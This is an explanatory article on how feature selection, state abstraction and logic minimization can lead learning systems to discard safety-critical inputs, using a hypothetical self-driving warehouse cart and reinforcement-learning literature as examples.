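# When learning systems decide a feature is irrelevant and it later matters for safety

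## How a learning system comes to ignore part of its input

A learning system is a program that gets its behavior from examples or trial and error, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that someone wrote. It receives each situation as a set of measurements. Each measured aspect, such as whether a path is blocked, is called a feature.

Learning systems tend to use the features that helped in training and ignore the rest. This is mostly a good thing, because fewer features mean less computation and fewer coincidences to mistake for patterns. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) searched for a useful subset of the 15 features in a set of credit card applications. The resulting decision tree had 16 nodes, compared with 44 in the original, and was slightly more accurate.

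A feature can make no difference in training and still matter afterwards. This problem is most serious when the feature is safety-critical, meaning that in at least some situations its value determines whether an action causes serious harm.

Take a warehouse cart that drives itself. (The cart is hypothetical, an invention for illustration; no published study describes it.) It has three yes/no inputs:

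- A: the path is blocked
- B: there is a load on board
- C: there is a person in the guarded area

The cart must stop if A or C holds, regardless of B. A learner is therefore right to ignore B, but if it ignores C, it will eventually drive at somebody. Yet the learner discards both features by the same operation, and the training data may support discarding C as much as discarding B.

### States, rewards and policies

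A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The cart's three inputs give it eight states. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. In each state, the learner picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the immediate result. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. The learner tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

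The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six components: the states, the actions, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

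The quantity that matters most for the question of relevance is the Q-value: the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and acting by a given policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy it has the name Q\*, and it satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V\*(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V\*(s′) is the Q\* of the best action in s′. Suppose the cart is one step from its drop-off point with a clear path. Delivering pays 10 and ends the task, waiting costs 1, and γ is 0.9. Going now has a Q\*-value of 10. Waiting one step and then going has −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. So the cart should go.

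In supervised learning, the system learns from examples instead of rewards. It gets a list of situations, each with the right answer attached (here "stop" or "go"), and looks for a rule that reproduces the answers. The problem with C arises in both kinds of learning.

### Four ways to drop an input

The most direct way to make a system ignore a feature is to delete it before learning starts. Engineers do this by hand, and feature-selection algorithms do it automatically, sometimes with odd results. John and colleagues give the example of medical records that include each patient's social security number. An algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the diagnosis will discard the symptoms and keep the social security number, which by itself identifies every patient in the training set but is useless for diagnosing new ones.

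A system can also ignore a feature by merging states that differ only in that feature. This is called state abstraction. Formally, it is a function φ from the original states to a smaller set. For the cart, φ(A, B, C) = (A, B) reduces eight states to four. In Abel's example, an agent walks down a wide hallway toward an exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect which move is best, so all the positions in a row can count as one state. For a hallway N squares wide and M squares long, this reduces the number of states from N × M to M.

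A learner that produces explicit rules can leave the feature out of the conditions. For example, the rule "If A, stop; otherwise go" does not test the reading from the person sensor, although the system still receives it.

In a neural network, or any system that adds up weighted inputs, the feature can get a weight near zero. Say the cart stops when w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C exceeds 0.5, and training has produced weights of 1, 0 and 0.02. A person in the guarded area (C = 1) then adds only 0.02 to the total, and the cart drives on. Networks have many layers of such sums, and they can also end up merging states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network's internal features can be read as a state abstraction. If two states produce the same internal features, every later layer treats them as one state, even though no engineer decided to merge them.

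In all of these cases, the cart goes when the path is clear, whatever the value of C. The cases differ in how hard the mistake is to undo. A rule learner can add a condition on C later, and further training can raise a weight. But if someone has deleted C upstream, or merged the states before the learner receives them, further training cannot recover C, and someone has to change the input.

### An input that nobody measured

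A system that lacks a feature entirely is easy to confuse with one that has learned to ignore it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road with an ambulance behind it, the agent keeps driving. Its representation has no feature for emergency vehicles, so it can't distinguish this situation from one without an ambulance, and more practice in the simulator can't help.

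That agent resembles a cart with no person sensor, whereas the cart in the running example has the sensor and receives its readings. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction, between details that a model leaves out because they are "believed to be irrelevant" and information that it lacks because nobody knew or observed it. The difference matters in practice because an engineer who suspects that the cart ignores C can search the logs for it, plot it against the cart's decisions, and retrain. Without a sensor, the logs would contain no readings of C to check.

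The distinction becomes less clear once someone merges C away, because the learner is then in the same position as the ambulance agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that one report of an unacceptable action proves that a merged state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable reports can rule this out, because another real situation merged into the same state may still be dangerous. For example, a thousand uneventful runs of the cart with "path clear, load on board" are little evidence of safety if the guarded area was empty each time.

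Tests that only observe behavior can't always distinguish the two problems either. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested embodied AI models, the kind that control robots, on household-style tasks in a safe layout and again after a change in the surroundings made the usual actions hazardous.

The models succeeded in an average of 85.9% of the safe scenes and set off the hazard in 83.6% of the altered ones, using nearly the same sequence of actions in both. They identified the target object correctly every time, so misidentification doesn't explain the failures. These figures don't show whether the models failed to detect the hazard or detected it and gave it no weight.

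### Why the person sensor can look irrelevant

The training distribution is the mix of situations that a system meets in training, with their frequencies. Any judgment that C is irrelevant rests on that mix, and John and colleagues give the judgment an exact form. Let X be a feature, S all the other features and Y the right answer. X is strongly relevant if there is some combination of values, with probability above zero, for which

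p(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ p(Y = y | S = s)

A feature X is strongly relevant if it adds information about the answer even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds information only once some of the other features are removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

Now suppose the warehouse kept the guarded area locked during all the training runs, so C was always "no". Combinations with C = yes have probability zero and fall outside the definition, and learning that C = no adds nothing. C is therefore irrelevant, which is correct for the training runs. B is also irrelevant, but for a much better reason, because B varied and the right answer stayed the same. The data contain a test of B but not of C, and the label "irrelevant" doesn't show this difference. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* restates these definitions and advises that a learner discard all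 irrelevant features, which here would include the person sensor.

Or suppose C varied, but rarely. In 10,000 logged situations, a person was in the guarded area five times. In two of those, the path was also blocked, so the cart had to stop anyway. In the other three, only C required a stop. The rule "stop if A" is wrong only in those three situations, so it is 99.97% accurate. C is strongly relevant by the exact definition, but a learner that accepts slightly lower accuracy for a simpler rule will still drop it, because three errors look like noise.

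Both cases are more likely for safety-critical features than for ordinary ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that training sets can be skewed because some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect and some events happen too rarely. For example, collecting data on how a half-trained cart responds to people in its path would put those people at risk.

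C can also look irrelevant because another feature duplicated it. If the only thing that ever blocked the path in training was a person in the guarded area, A and C always had the same value, and each adds nothing once the other is known. Neither is then strongly relevant, though the cart needs at least one of them. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, note the same thing for reinforcement learning. If a variable that always matters is duplicated, an agent can ignore either copy but not both. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) calls the strong criterion too restrictive because it throws out both features. A more careful learner keeps one of the two, but nothing in the data favors C. If it keeps A, the cart will miss a person who steps in from the side.

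Ordinary data preparation can create inputs that are almost as redundant as exact duplicates. John and colleagues give the example of encoding a color with four possible values as four yes/no inputs. Any three of them determine the fourth, so each of the four is irrelevant under most definitions of relevance.

The remaining possibility is that the reward did not register the harm, even though C may have varied often. In the earlier example, the cart is one step from its drop-off point. If its reward covers deliveries and waiting but not people, moving is worth 10 and waiting 8 whether or not somebody is in the guarded area, so C is irrelevant to earning that reward. If the reward also includes a penalty of 100 for moving while C holds, and the person will have left by the next step, moving now is worth −90 and waiting is still worth 8, so waiting becomes the best action.

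*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and drenches pedestrians, which is optimal behavior if its objective is travel time. The paper also distinguishes observing an effect from knowing that it is undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no reason to avoid doing it again. The extreme case is a constant reward. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* treats all the state variables in a simulated taxi task as irrelevant to the reward of a single move, because every move has a reward of -1.

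The main reason to distinguish these causes is that they need different fixes. More logging from the same warehouse helps only if C varied rarely, and even then it helps slowly, because another 10,000 situations would add only about three informative ones. If the area was locked, someone has to unlock it or simulate a person in it. If A duplicated C, the training set needs situations in which A and C differ. If the reward has no term for people, the system will keep learning that C doesn't matter, whatever data is added.

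### Relevant to what, and where?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these shifts into three kinds: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. The cart faces a covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the right answer for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For the cart, the correct rule was always "stop if A or C", but the guarded area is now open.

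If C never varied, or if A always duplicated it, the cart's mistake doesn't show until a shift occurs. If C varied rarely, the cart fails about three times in 10,000 situations even without a shift, and a shift only makes these failures more frequent. If the reward was faulty, the cart may have been endangering people since the first day of training without its score reflecting it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that good results in training can be evidence of how a system will behave after a shift only if some known relation connects the training situations to the later ones. In the locked warehouse, "stop if A" and "stop if A or C" both fit the data perfectly, so the preference for the second rule has to come from somewhere else, such as a person who knows what the sensor is for.

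Relevance also changes with the task. Abel describes a hiker who can return to camp across a bridge using a mental map of six places, without tracking the clouds or the breeze. The same map would be useless for other problems. Relevance can change during a task, too. In the taxi simulation that Jong and Stone used, the passenger's destination does not affect the best move until the passenger is aboard, and then it matters in all but four of the 25 grid positions.

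"C is irrelevant" can be true or false only relative to a task, a reward and a set of situations. C is irrelevant to a program that only counts the cart's deliveries, and it will stay so. For the program that drives the cart, C was irrelevant only while the area stayed locked.

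## State abstraction: ignoring what does not change the best action

Merging states that differ only in an ignored feature does no harm if those states agree on everything the learner needs. Researchers have defined what the learner needs in several ways. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) organizes these definitions into five rules.

### Five rules for merging states

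Under each rule, a learner may merge two states only if they share something. From the strictest rule to the loosest, they must share:

1. The model: every action brings the same reward in both states, and the same probability of moving to each merged state.
2. All Q-values: every action has the same Q-value in both states, whichever policy the learner follows afterwards.
3. The optimal Q-values: every action has the same Q\* in both states.
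4. The best action and its value.
5. The best action only.

A merge that satisfies one rule also satisfies every looser one, but going from the first rule to the second requires a restriction. Suppose B changes neither rewards nor transitions, but the policy takes a detour when the cart is loaded. B then changes that policy's Q-values, so "whichever policy" has to mean any policy that ignores B. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, attach a similar condition to a related measure of how alike two states are. The first rule is still in use. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it and proves it equivalent to a condition from a more abstract branch of mathematics.

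The rules differ in what a learner can still achieve after the merge. In planning, the learner knows the rewards and transition probabilities and computes a policy from them. In Q-learning, it estimates Q-values from experience instead. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took toward

r + γ · max Q(φ(s′), a′)

which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the merged state it reached. In a companion paper, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize the results:

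| Merged states share | Does planning give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | Yes |
| All Q-values | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal Q-values | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the Q-values may never settle unless the learner keeps to a fixed way of acting while it learns |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

The fourth rule scores close to the maximum in this table, but it can discard information about danger. Suppose waiting is the cart's best action in two states and is worth 8 in both. In the first state, the floor ahead is wet and going is worth 7. In the second, a person is in the guarded area and going is worth −90. The third rule forbids merging these states, but the fourth allows it. After the merge, waiting is still the best action, but the cart has only one estimate of the value of going. If the wet floor is a thousand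 times more common than the person, that estimate is about 6.9.

This makes no difference to a cart that always takes the best action. But some Q-learners explore by sometimes picking worse actions, with lower probability the lower the Q-value. If the probability is proportional to e^Q, the cart with separate states will practically never try going when there is a person in the area, while the cart with merged states will try it about a quarter of the time.

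If the reward penalizes driving at people, none of the five rules permits merging C away, because the best action depends on C. Someone might still do it on the strength of data in which the guarded area was nearly always empty. Planning then needs a single reward for each merged state, which Abel defines as a weighted average over the original states. Take the cart one step from its drop-off point again, with a clear path and a penalty of 100 for moving while C holds, and let w be the weight on the states with a person. Going is worth 10 − 100w. Waiting leads back to the same merged state, so the planner has lost the information that the person will have left by the next step, and waiting is worth

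−1 + 0.9 × (10 − 100w) = 8 − 90w

Going has the higher value whenever w is below 0.2, so the cart will drive ahead even if a person is in the area 19% of the time.

### Earlier algorithms, and what "safe" means in them

Li and colleagues were organizing ideas that were already in use. Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm, from 1991, grows a tree that separates states when their Q-values differ, which corresponds to the third rule. Their paper, *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, reports that in one test domain G reliably reached the optimal policy, while none of their neural network runs did. Andrew McCallum's "utile distinctions", from 1995, correspond to the fourth rule. McCallum's algorithm adds a feature to its representation if different values of the feature predict different future rewards. Both algorithms start with few distinctions and leave a feature out until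 they find evidence that it matters.

Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method divides a task into subtasks and lets each subtask ignore different features. In the simulated taxi task, the subtask of fetching the passenger can ignore the passenger's destination. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that such omissions reduce the number of values MAXQ has to store from 14,000 to 632. Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000.

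Dietterich presents the conditions for these omissions as conditions for "safe state abstraction", and Andre and Russell (2002) use the same phrase in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In this literature, "safe" means that the learner can still reach a policy that is optimal in some defined sense, not that the policy avoids harm. For Andre and Russell, the optimal policy is the best one consistent with a partial program that a human wrote. If the cart's reward has no term for people, and people have no effect on its deliveries, C is irrelevant under all five rules. Merging states that differ only in C is then "safe", unless someone also requires merged states to agree on a separate measure of harm.

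### Irrelevant now, decisive one step earlier

Jong and Stone worked with the fifth and loosest rule. Divide the features into a set X to keep and a set Y to drop. Y is policy-irrelevant at a state s if there is some action a for which

Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that agrees with s on X

In other words, some action is optimal at s and stays optimal however Y changes. If several actions tie for best, the states need to share only one of them.

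This seems like exactly the right test for whether an agent can ignore something. Jong and Stone give a four-state example in which it goes wrong. There are two features, X and Y, each 0 or 1, and two actions, which their diagram shows as solid and dashed arrows. From X = 0, the agent moves to one of the two states with X = 1, acts once more, and is done. One of those two states is rich and the other is poor, and Y distinguishes them:

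| State | Solid action | Dashed action |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | Pays 0, leads to the rich state | Pays 1, leads to the poor state |
| X = 1, rich | Pays 3, ends | Pays 3, ends |
| X = 1, poor | Pays 0, ends | Pays 1, ends |

The best plan from X = 0 is solid, for a total of 3, while starting with dashed gives at most 2. The policy "solid at X = 0, dashed at X = 1" is optimal and never uses Y, so Y is policy-irrelevant in every state.

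If the rich state is merged with the poor one, both actions lead from X = 0 to the same merged state, which has some value v. Solid then seems to be worth 0 + v and dashed 1 + v, so dashed looks better whatever v is, and the agent learns to collect 2 instead of 3. The merged states are enough to express the optimal policy but not to learn it, a distinction Jong and Stone credit to McCallum.

The same thing can happen with a safety-critical feature. Suppose the cart can go down to its drop-off point by a short ramp that people use as a walkway or a long ramp that is always empty. On either ramp, the best action is to brake as hard as possible whether or not anybody is there, so the presence of people is policy-irrelevant on the ramps, even if the reward penalizes collisions heavily. But at the top, where the cart chooses a ramp, the presence of people is the only reason to take the long one.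 If a learner merges the two ramps, the only remaining difference between them is their length, and it will choose the short one.

### Testing for irrelevance

In practice, the learner has to estimate the Q\*-values, and ties make the estimates misleading. In one run on the four-state task, two Q-values that should both have been 3 came out as 3.00 and 2.60. By these estimates, solid is best in the rich state and dashed in the poor one, so Y looks relevant when it isn't.

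Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times and applied a significance test. For each state and each pair of actions, the test measures how well the 25 runs fit the hypothesis that action a is at least as good as action a′. The result is close to 0 if a is clearly worse, close to 1 if it is clearly better, and a random number in between if the two are tied. They scored each action by its lowest result over all rival actions and all values of Y, because one clear failure disqualifies the action. The highest score among the actions is p. They rejected the hypothesis that Y is irrelevant if p was below 0.05. On the four-state task, p was 0.367 and 0.731 for Y, and no higher than 0.001 for X.

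They describe the 0.05 threshold as conservative because p was consistently orders of magnitude smaller for features that mattered. But the test assumes a feature is irrelevant unless there is evidence against it. If none of the 25 runs visited a state with a person in the guarded area, the Q-values for those states are still at their starting values. Suppose those values were random, the cart has two actions, and one is clearly best when the area is empty. The test would then classify the person sensor as irrelevant 95% of the time.

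Jong and Stone next used the taxi task, which has 500 states: 25 positions for the taxi, five locations for the passenger (four landmarks or inside the taxi) and four destinations. Each of the 25 learning runs took about 75,000 steps. As expected, the test classified the destination as irrelevant before pickup and relevant almost everywhere afterwards.

Testing every set of features in every state would take too long, so the researchers tested only the states that came up on 20 trips and had a rule learner generalize from those. It recovered the rule about the destination, but it also produced a wrong rule that the taxi's vertical position is irrelevant when the passenger is aboard and the taxi is in the rightmost column. Going left is usually best from that column, except when the passenger's destination is the landmark in the top right corner. The rule learner generalized from the usual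 case and left out this exception.

Jong and Stone expected such errors, so they use each abstraction only inside an option instead of merging states permanently. An option is a temporary course of action that the agent can choose just as it chooses a single move. While the option runs, the agent ignores the feature. The option ends as soon as the agent leaves the region where the feature seemed irrelevant. It also has a 1% chance of ending at every step inside the region, so that the agent can escape a bad abstraction. The agent's top level still receives all the features and learns to avoid options that lead to low reward.

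On larger taxi maps, 10 squares by 10 with random obstacles, the agent with options reached an optimal policy much faster than an ordinary Q-learner, even though it had more values to estimate.

With this design, a cart would never lose C permanently. However, the agent finds out that an abstraction is bad by acting on it and losing reward. In a taxi simulation, it loses a few points, but a cart would have to endanger someone first. An option that stays inside its region has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it runs for 100 steps on average.

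### Carrying an abstraction over to new tasks

Finding out which features matter can take longer than learning the task, so it is worthwhile mainly when the result can be reused for other tasks. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that selects features for later target tasks by first solving m source tasks drawn at random from the same distribution. It applies one of the five rules to each solution and lists the features the rule needs. It keeps every feature that appears on at least one list and drops the rest before learning the target task.

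In their demonstration, the features that the algorithm keeps depend on the rule. The demonstration uses a small grid world with four features: horizontal position, vertical position, a color and a counter. One action changes the color and carries a penalty that depends on the current color. With the third rule, the algorithm keeps the color and both coordinates. With the fourth, it keeps only the coordinates, because the color affects only the penalty for an action that the agent should never take. This is a harmless version of the wet-floor case. With the fifth, it keeps only the horizontal position, and planning with that feature alone gives a suboptimal policy in the target tasks.

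Keeping a feature if even one source task needed it is cautious, which is good for safety. A single source task with a person in the guarded area is enough to keep C, provided the reward accounts for people. But the guarantees Walsh and colleagues prove hold only for large m. They warn that with few source tasks, or a rare target task, the selected features may not be enough to find the optimal policy.

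It is easy to work out how large m has to be. If a type of task has frequency q, the chance that m independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)^m. For a type that makes up 1% of tasks, 50 source tasks give

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

So the algorithm is more likely than not to drop a feature that only this type needs. To get the chance of a miss below 5%, it has to solve about 300 source tasks, or about 3,000 if the frequency is one in a thousand. Over 100 later tasks, the chance that the system meets the rare type at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Multiplying this by the chance of a miss gives a 38% chance that the algorithm drops the feature and the system then needs it.

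Walsh and colleagues also mention a possible extension that combines the source tasks less cautiously, which would lose some information but still work well in general. This would remove the algorithm's main protection for a feature like C, which few source tasks need.

### Merging states that are almost equal

Exact equality is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed the third rule: a learner may merge two states if, for every action, their Q\*-values differ by at most ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most

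2ε / (1 − γ)²

of value from any starting state. The proof has three steps. First, the merged problem's Q-values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Second, an action that looks best in the merged problem can therefore be worse than the true best action by at most twice that amount, because one action may look too good and the other too bad. Third, the agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

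With γ = 0.95, the value in their experiments, the bound is 800ε. For ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 8 out of a maximum possible value of 20. At ε = 0.025, the bound reaches 20 and guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, it already guarantees nothing at ε = 0.005. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions, a relaxed version of the first rule, has a weaker bound that also grows with the number of states. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a version that depends only on the number of merged states.

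When ε was small enough, the experiments went better than the bound required. Abel and colleagues first solved each task completely and then merged states. In a version of the taxi task with 626 states, performance held up until ε was about 0.025, and then fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the task being all-or-nothing, because the agent can't earn the reward once merging destroys information critical for delivering the passenger. In a randomly generated task with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly.

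A more basic safety problem with a bound of this kind is that it limits only the loss of expected total reward, and that loss can come from a small certain loss or a small chance of a terrible one. Suppose the cart's rewards run from −90, for delivering while driving at a person, to 10, for an ordinary delivery. Wasting one point for certain then lowers the expected reward as much as a 1% risk of the 100-point penalty. On the scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is one unit, so a guarantee of "at most 8" leaves room for eight such incidents. To bring the guaranteed chance of a single incident below one in a million, ε would have to be about a billionth, even ignoring the time the cart saves by not waiting, and hardly any states would then be similar enough to merge.

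Minefield, one of the paper's test tasks, shows why scale matters. An ordinary move earns a reward of 0.2 and a move onto a mine earns 0, so hitting a mine lowers the reward by a fifth of the maximum. With ε at 0.5, the paper's listed value for this task, the rule can merge two states even if the same move hits a mine in one and not in the other. The resulting policies were nearly optimal by the task's own measure. If mines mattered more than these rewards imply, the bound would not reflect that unless the rewards were changed.

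Rather than checking any of these rules state by state, developers can train a large neural network to give similar internal representations to states with similar rewards and transitions. Luo and colleagues tested five methods of this kind in 370 task configurations with added distractions such as random noise and moving backgrounds. Training on the similarity measure brought only a marginal benefit by itself, and one of the strong performers was a standard algorithm with no such training. The distractions were designed to develop independently of the task and never affect the reward, so the tests measure how well a network filters out real noise. They don't cover a feature like C, which may behave like noise throughout training and matter afterwards.

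### Choosing which concepts an agent may use

The most recent application works in the opposite direction, cutting a long list of candidate features down to a short list that the agent may use. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that base their decisions on yes/no concepts that people can understand, such as "paddle position above 0". Using fewer concepts makes the agent easier to interpret, but so far experts have mostly picked them by trial and error.

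Their algorithm selects k concepts from a bank of K. For every pair of states, it computes the largest difference in Q-value over all actions. If the selected concepts have the same values in both states, the agent can't distinguish them, and the difference counts as an error. The algorithm minimizes the sum of these errors while separating most pairs that call for different actions. The 2016 bound then applies, with ε as the largest difference within any pair the agent can't distinguish.

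In experiments with a quarter of the available concepts and perfect concept detectors, the algorithm beat the best alternative by 159% in a pole-balancing task, 28% in a grid world, 5% in a boxing game and 44% in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, but did poorly in Pong, the fifth environment. The diabetes result is the closest to a safety application, because the agent chooses insulin doses. The reward in that task combines penalties for high and low blood sugar, so the 44% gain doesn't measure how often blood sugar fell dangerously low.

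For rare hazards, the new algorithm improves on selecting concepts by how much they vary, one of the alternatives Raman and colleagues tested. A concept that is true once in 10,000 situations has almost no variance, so selecting by variance would make it among the first dropped. The new algorithm can select that concept if it separates states with very different Q-values.

However, the algorithm takes its states from recordings of an agent at work. If the guarded area was empty in all of them, there is no pair of states for C to separate, so C has no value.

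The other gap is in how the algorithm weighs the pairs. In its strict form, separating a pair counts only if every pair with a larger difference is also separated, so the worst confusions come first. Raman and colleagues relaxed this requirement in the experiments because they found it too pessimistic. Without it, only the total difference across the separated pairs matters. Suppose there is room for only one of two concepts. The first separates 1,000 pairs of states with a difference of 1 each, and the second separates five pairs with a difference of 100 each. The strict version picks the second concept, while the relaxed version picks the first because its total is 1,000 rather than 500.

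Even the right selection depends on how accurate its detectors are. Raman and colleagues prove that if every detector makes some errors, however few, there is always a pattern of errors that makes the agent confuse the two states with the largest difference. For example, a person detector with 99% accuracy offers little protection if the 1% it gets wrong are the situations with a person in them.

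A human supervisor can make up for some of this by correcting concepts while the agent is running. In tests with deliberately weakened agents and detectors, the new algorithm's selections led to the highest reward after such corrections, by 87% in the grid world and 0.5% in the boxing game. But a supervisor can only correct concepts that the agent uses, so if the algorithm has left out "person in the guarded area", a supervisor who sees someone walk in has no concept to correct.

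## Logic minimization: treating unseen cases as free choices

Logic minimization is an older and more direct way to decide which inputs a rule can leave out when the inputs and output are all yes/no values. Circuit designers developed it because a shorter formula needs fewer components. A minimizer takes a truth table, which gives the output for each combination of inputs, and searches for a short formula that reproduces it. In two-level minimization, the formula consists of terms joined by "or", and each term consists of inputs joined by "and". For example, "(A and not B) or C" has two terms.

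The table can have gaps. Some rows must have output 1, some must have output 0, and the rest are don't-care conditions, for which the minimizer may choose whichever output gives the simplest formula. This is the cart's table if the guarded area was locked during training:

| A: path blocked | B: load on board | C: person in area | Correct output | Output in the training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
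| 0 | 0 | 0 | go | go |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | go | go |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | stop | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | stop | stop |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | stop | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stop | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | stop | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | stop | none |

If the last four rows count as don't-cares, the shortest formula is "stop if A".

### How the minimizer gets there

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm is the standard exact method. It first merges rows that differ in one input, using only rows whose output must be 1 ("stop") or is a don't-care. Rows 100 and 110 merge into 1-0, where the dash means that B no longer matters (classifier systems, a family of rule learners, use "#" for this). Rows 101 and 111, both don't-cares, merge into 1-1. These two results then merge into 1--, which is "stop if A". The four don't-care rows also merge with each other into --1, which is "stop if C". No further merges are possible, so A and C are the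 candidate terms.

The algorithm then picks the fewest candidates that cover every row where the output must be 1. It doesn't have to cover the don't-care rows. A covers both recorded "stop" rows and C covers neither, so in this last step the algorithm drops C, the condition that would have protected people.

B and C disappear through the same kind of merge, but B's merge joined two recorded rows with the same answer, while C's joined a recorded row to an unrecorded one.

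A single extra record can change the result. If the log contained row 001 (clear path, no load, a person in the area) with the answer "stop", only C could cover it, and the shortest formula would be "stop if A or C". That formula also gets row 011 right, though the log still lacks that row. Adding row 101 instead would not change the formula, because the path is blocked and A already covers it.

The second step, choosing the smallest cover, is equivalent to the set cover problem, as Gherardi and Rotondo (2018) point out in *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems*. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Gherardi and Rotondo used Quine-McCluskey for functions of up to nine inputs and recommend an approximate method such as ESPRESSO for much larger ones.

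ESPRESSO repeatedly improves one list of terms instead of listing all the candidates. It usually starts with the rows that must be 1. In each cycle, one operation expands each term by dropping conditions, as long as the term doesn't cover a row that must be 0. Another removes redundant terms, and a third shrinks terms so that the next expansion can try a different direction. The result always agrees with the specified rows but may not be the shortest possible.

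For the cart, ESPRESSO can start with 100 and 110. It can't drop A from either, because the term would then include a recorded "go" row. It can drop B and C, because the resulting term includes no recorded "go" row. A condition therefore stays only if dropping it would misclassify a recorded row, and a locked warehouse can't produce such a row for C.

### A don't-care that nobody chose

In some problems, "don't care" means that the designer really does accept either option. *Cover Combinatorial Filters and their Minimization Problem (Extended Version)* (Zhang and Shell, 2020) describes a drone that can drive or fly around a house. It must fly over the grass and the spills in the pantry, and drive in the bedroom, where propellers would be too noisy. In the living room and kitchen, it can do either. The smallest controller has four internal states if the drone flies in both of those rooms,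 but only three if it flies in the living room and drives in the kitchen. Leaving the choice to the minimizer is safe here because the designer has considered both options and finds both acceptable.

Nobody has done that for the cart's four missing rows. They are don't-cares only because someone, or some piece of software, entered them that way. Cook, in *Minimizing boolean expressions*, demonstrates a Python module that accepts three sets of rows (ones, zeros and don't-cares) and works out the third set if the user supplies two. The same four training records can therefore give three different carts:

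| Rows entered as ones | Missing rows become | Shortest formula | With a person in the area, the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" rows | don't-cares | stop if A | goes if the path is clear |
| "Stop" rows | zeros, meaning "go" | stop if A and not C | always goes |
| "Go" rows | zeros, meaning "stop" | go if not A and not C | always stops |

The last formula is equivalent to the correct rule, "stop if A or C". It comes from recording when the cart may go and stopping it in every other case. But this approach would also stop the cart for a new, harmless input. If the cart had never carried a load in training, it would not move with one.

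### Describing a policy in words

Minimization can also produce an explanation of an existing system. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) use it to write a short description of the conditions under which a robot takes an action, so that human coworkers can ask about its behavior. They demonstrated their system on hand-written control logic and on policies from reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks. One aim was to help non-experts diagnose faults.

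Those demonstrations are evidence that the method works with different kinds of controllers, but not that its descriptions are reliable for states the robot never visited. For those states, the wording depends on how the minimizer treats missing rows.

Suppose one cart has the correct rule, another has "stop if A", and both have operated only with the area locked. If we treat the missing rows as don't-cares, we get the same description for both carts: "stops when the path is blocked". This is accurate for every recorded state, but a coworker can't learn from it whether the person sensor has any effect. If we treat the missing rows as zeros, we get "stops when the path is blocked and nobody is in the guarded area" for both. This is a worse prediction, but it is strange enough that somebody might check the log.

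### Completing a partial table and compiling it into a network

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses ESPRESSO for the learning itself. Its algorithm, MACCHIATO, learns a logical formula from some labeled rows of a truth table and then builds a neural network that computes exactly that formula. This reverses the usual order in interpretability research, where researchers train a network first and then try to work out what it computes.

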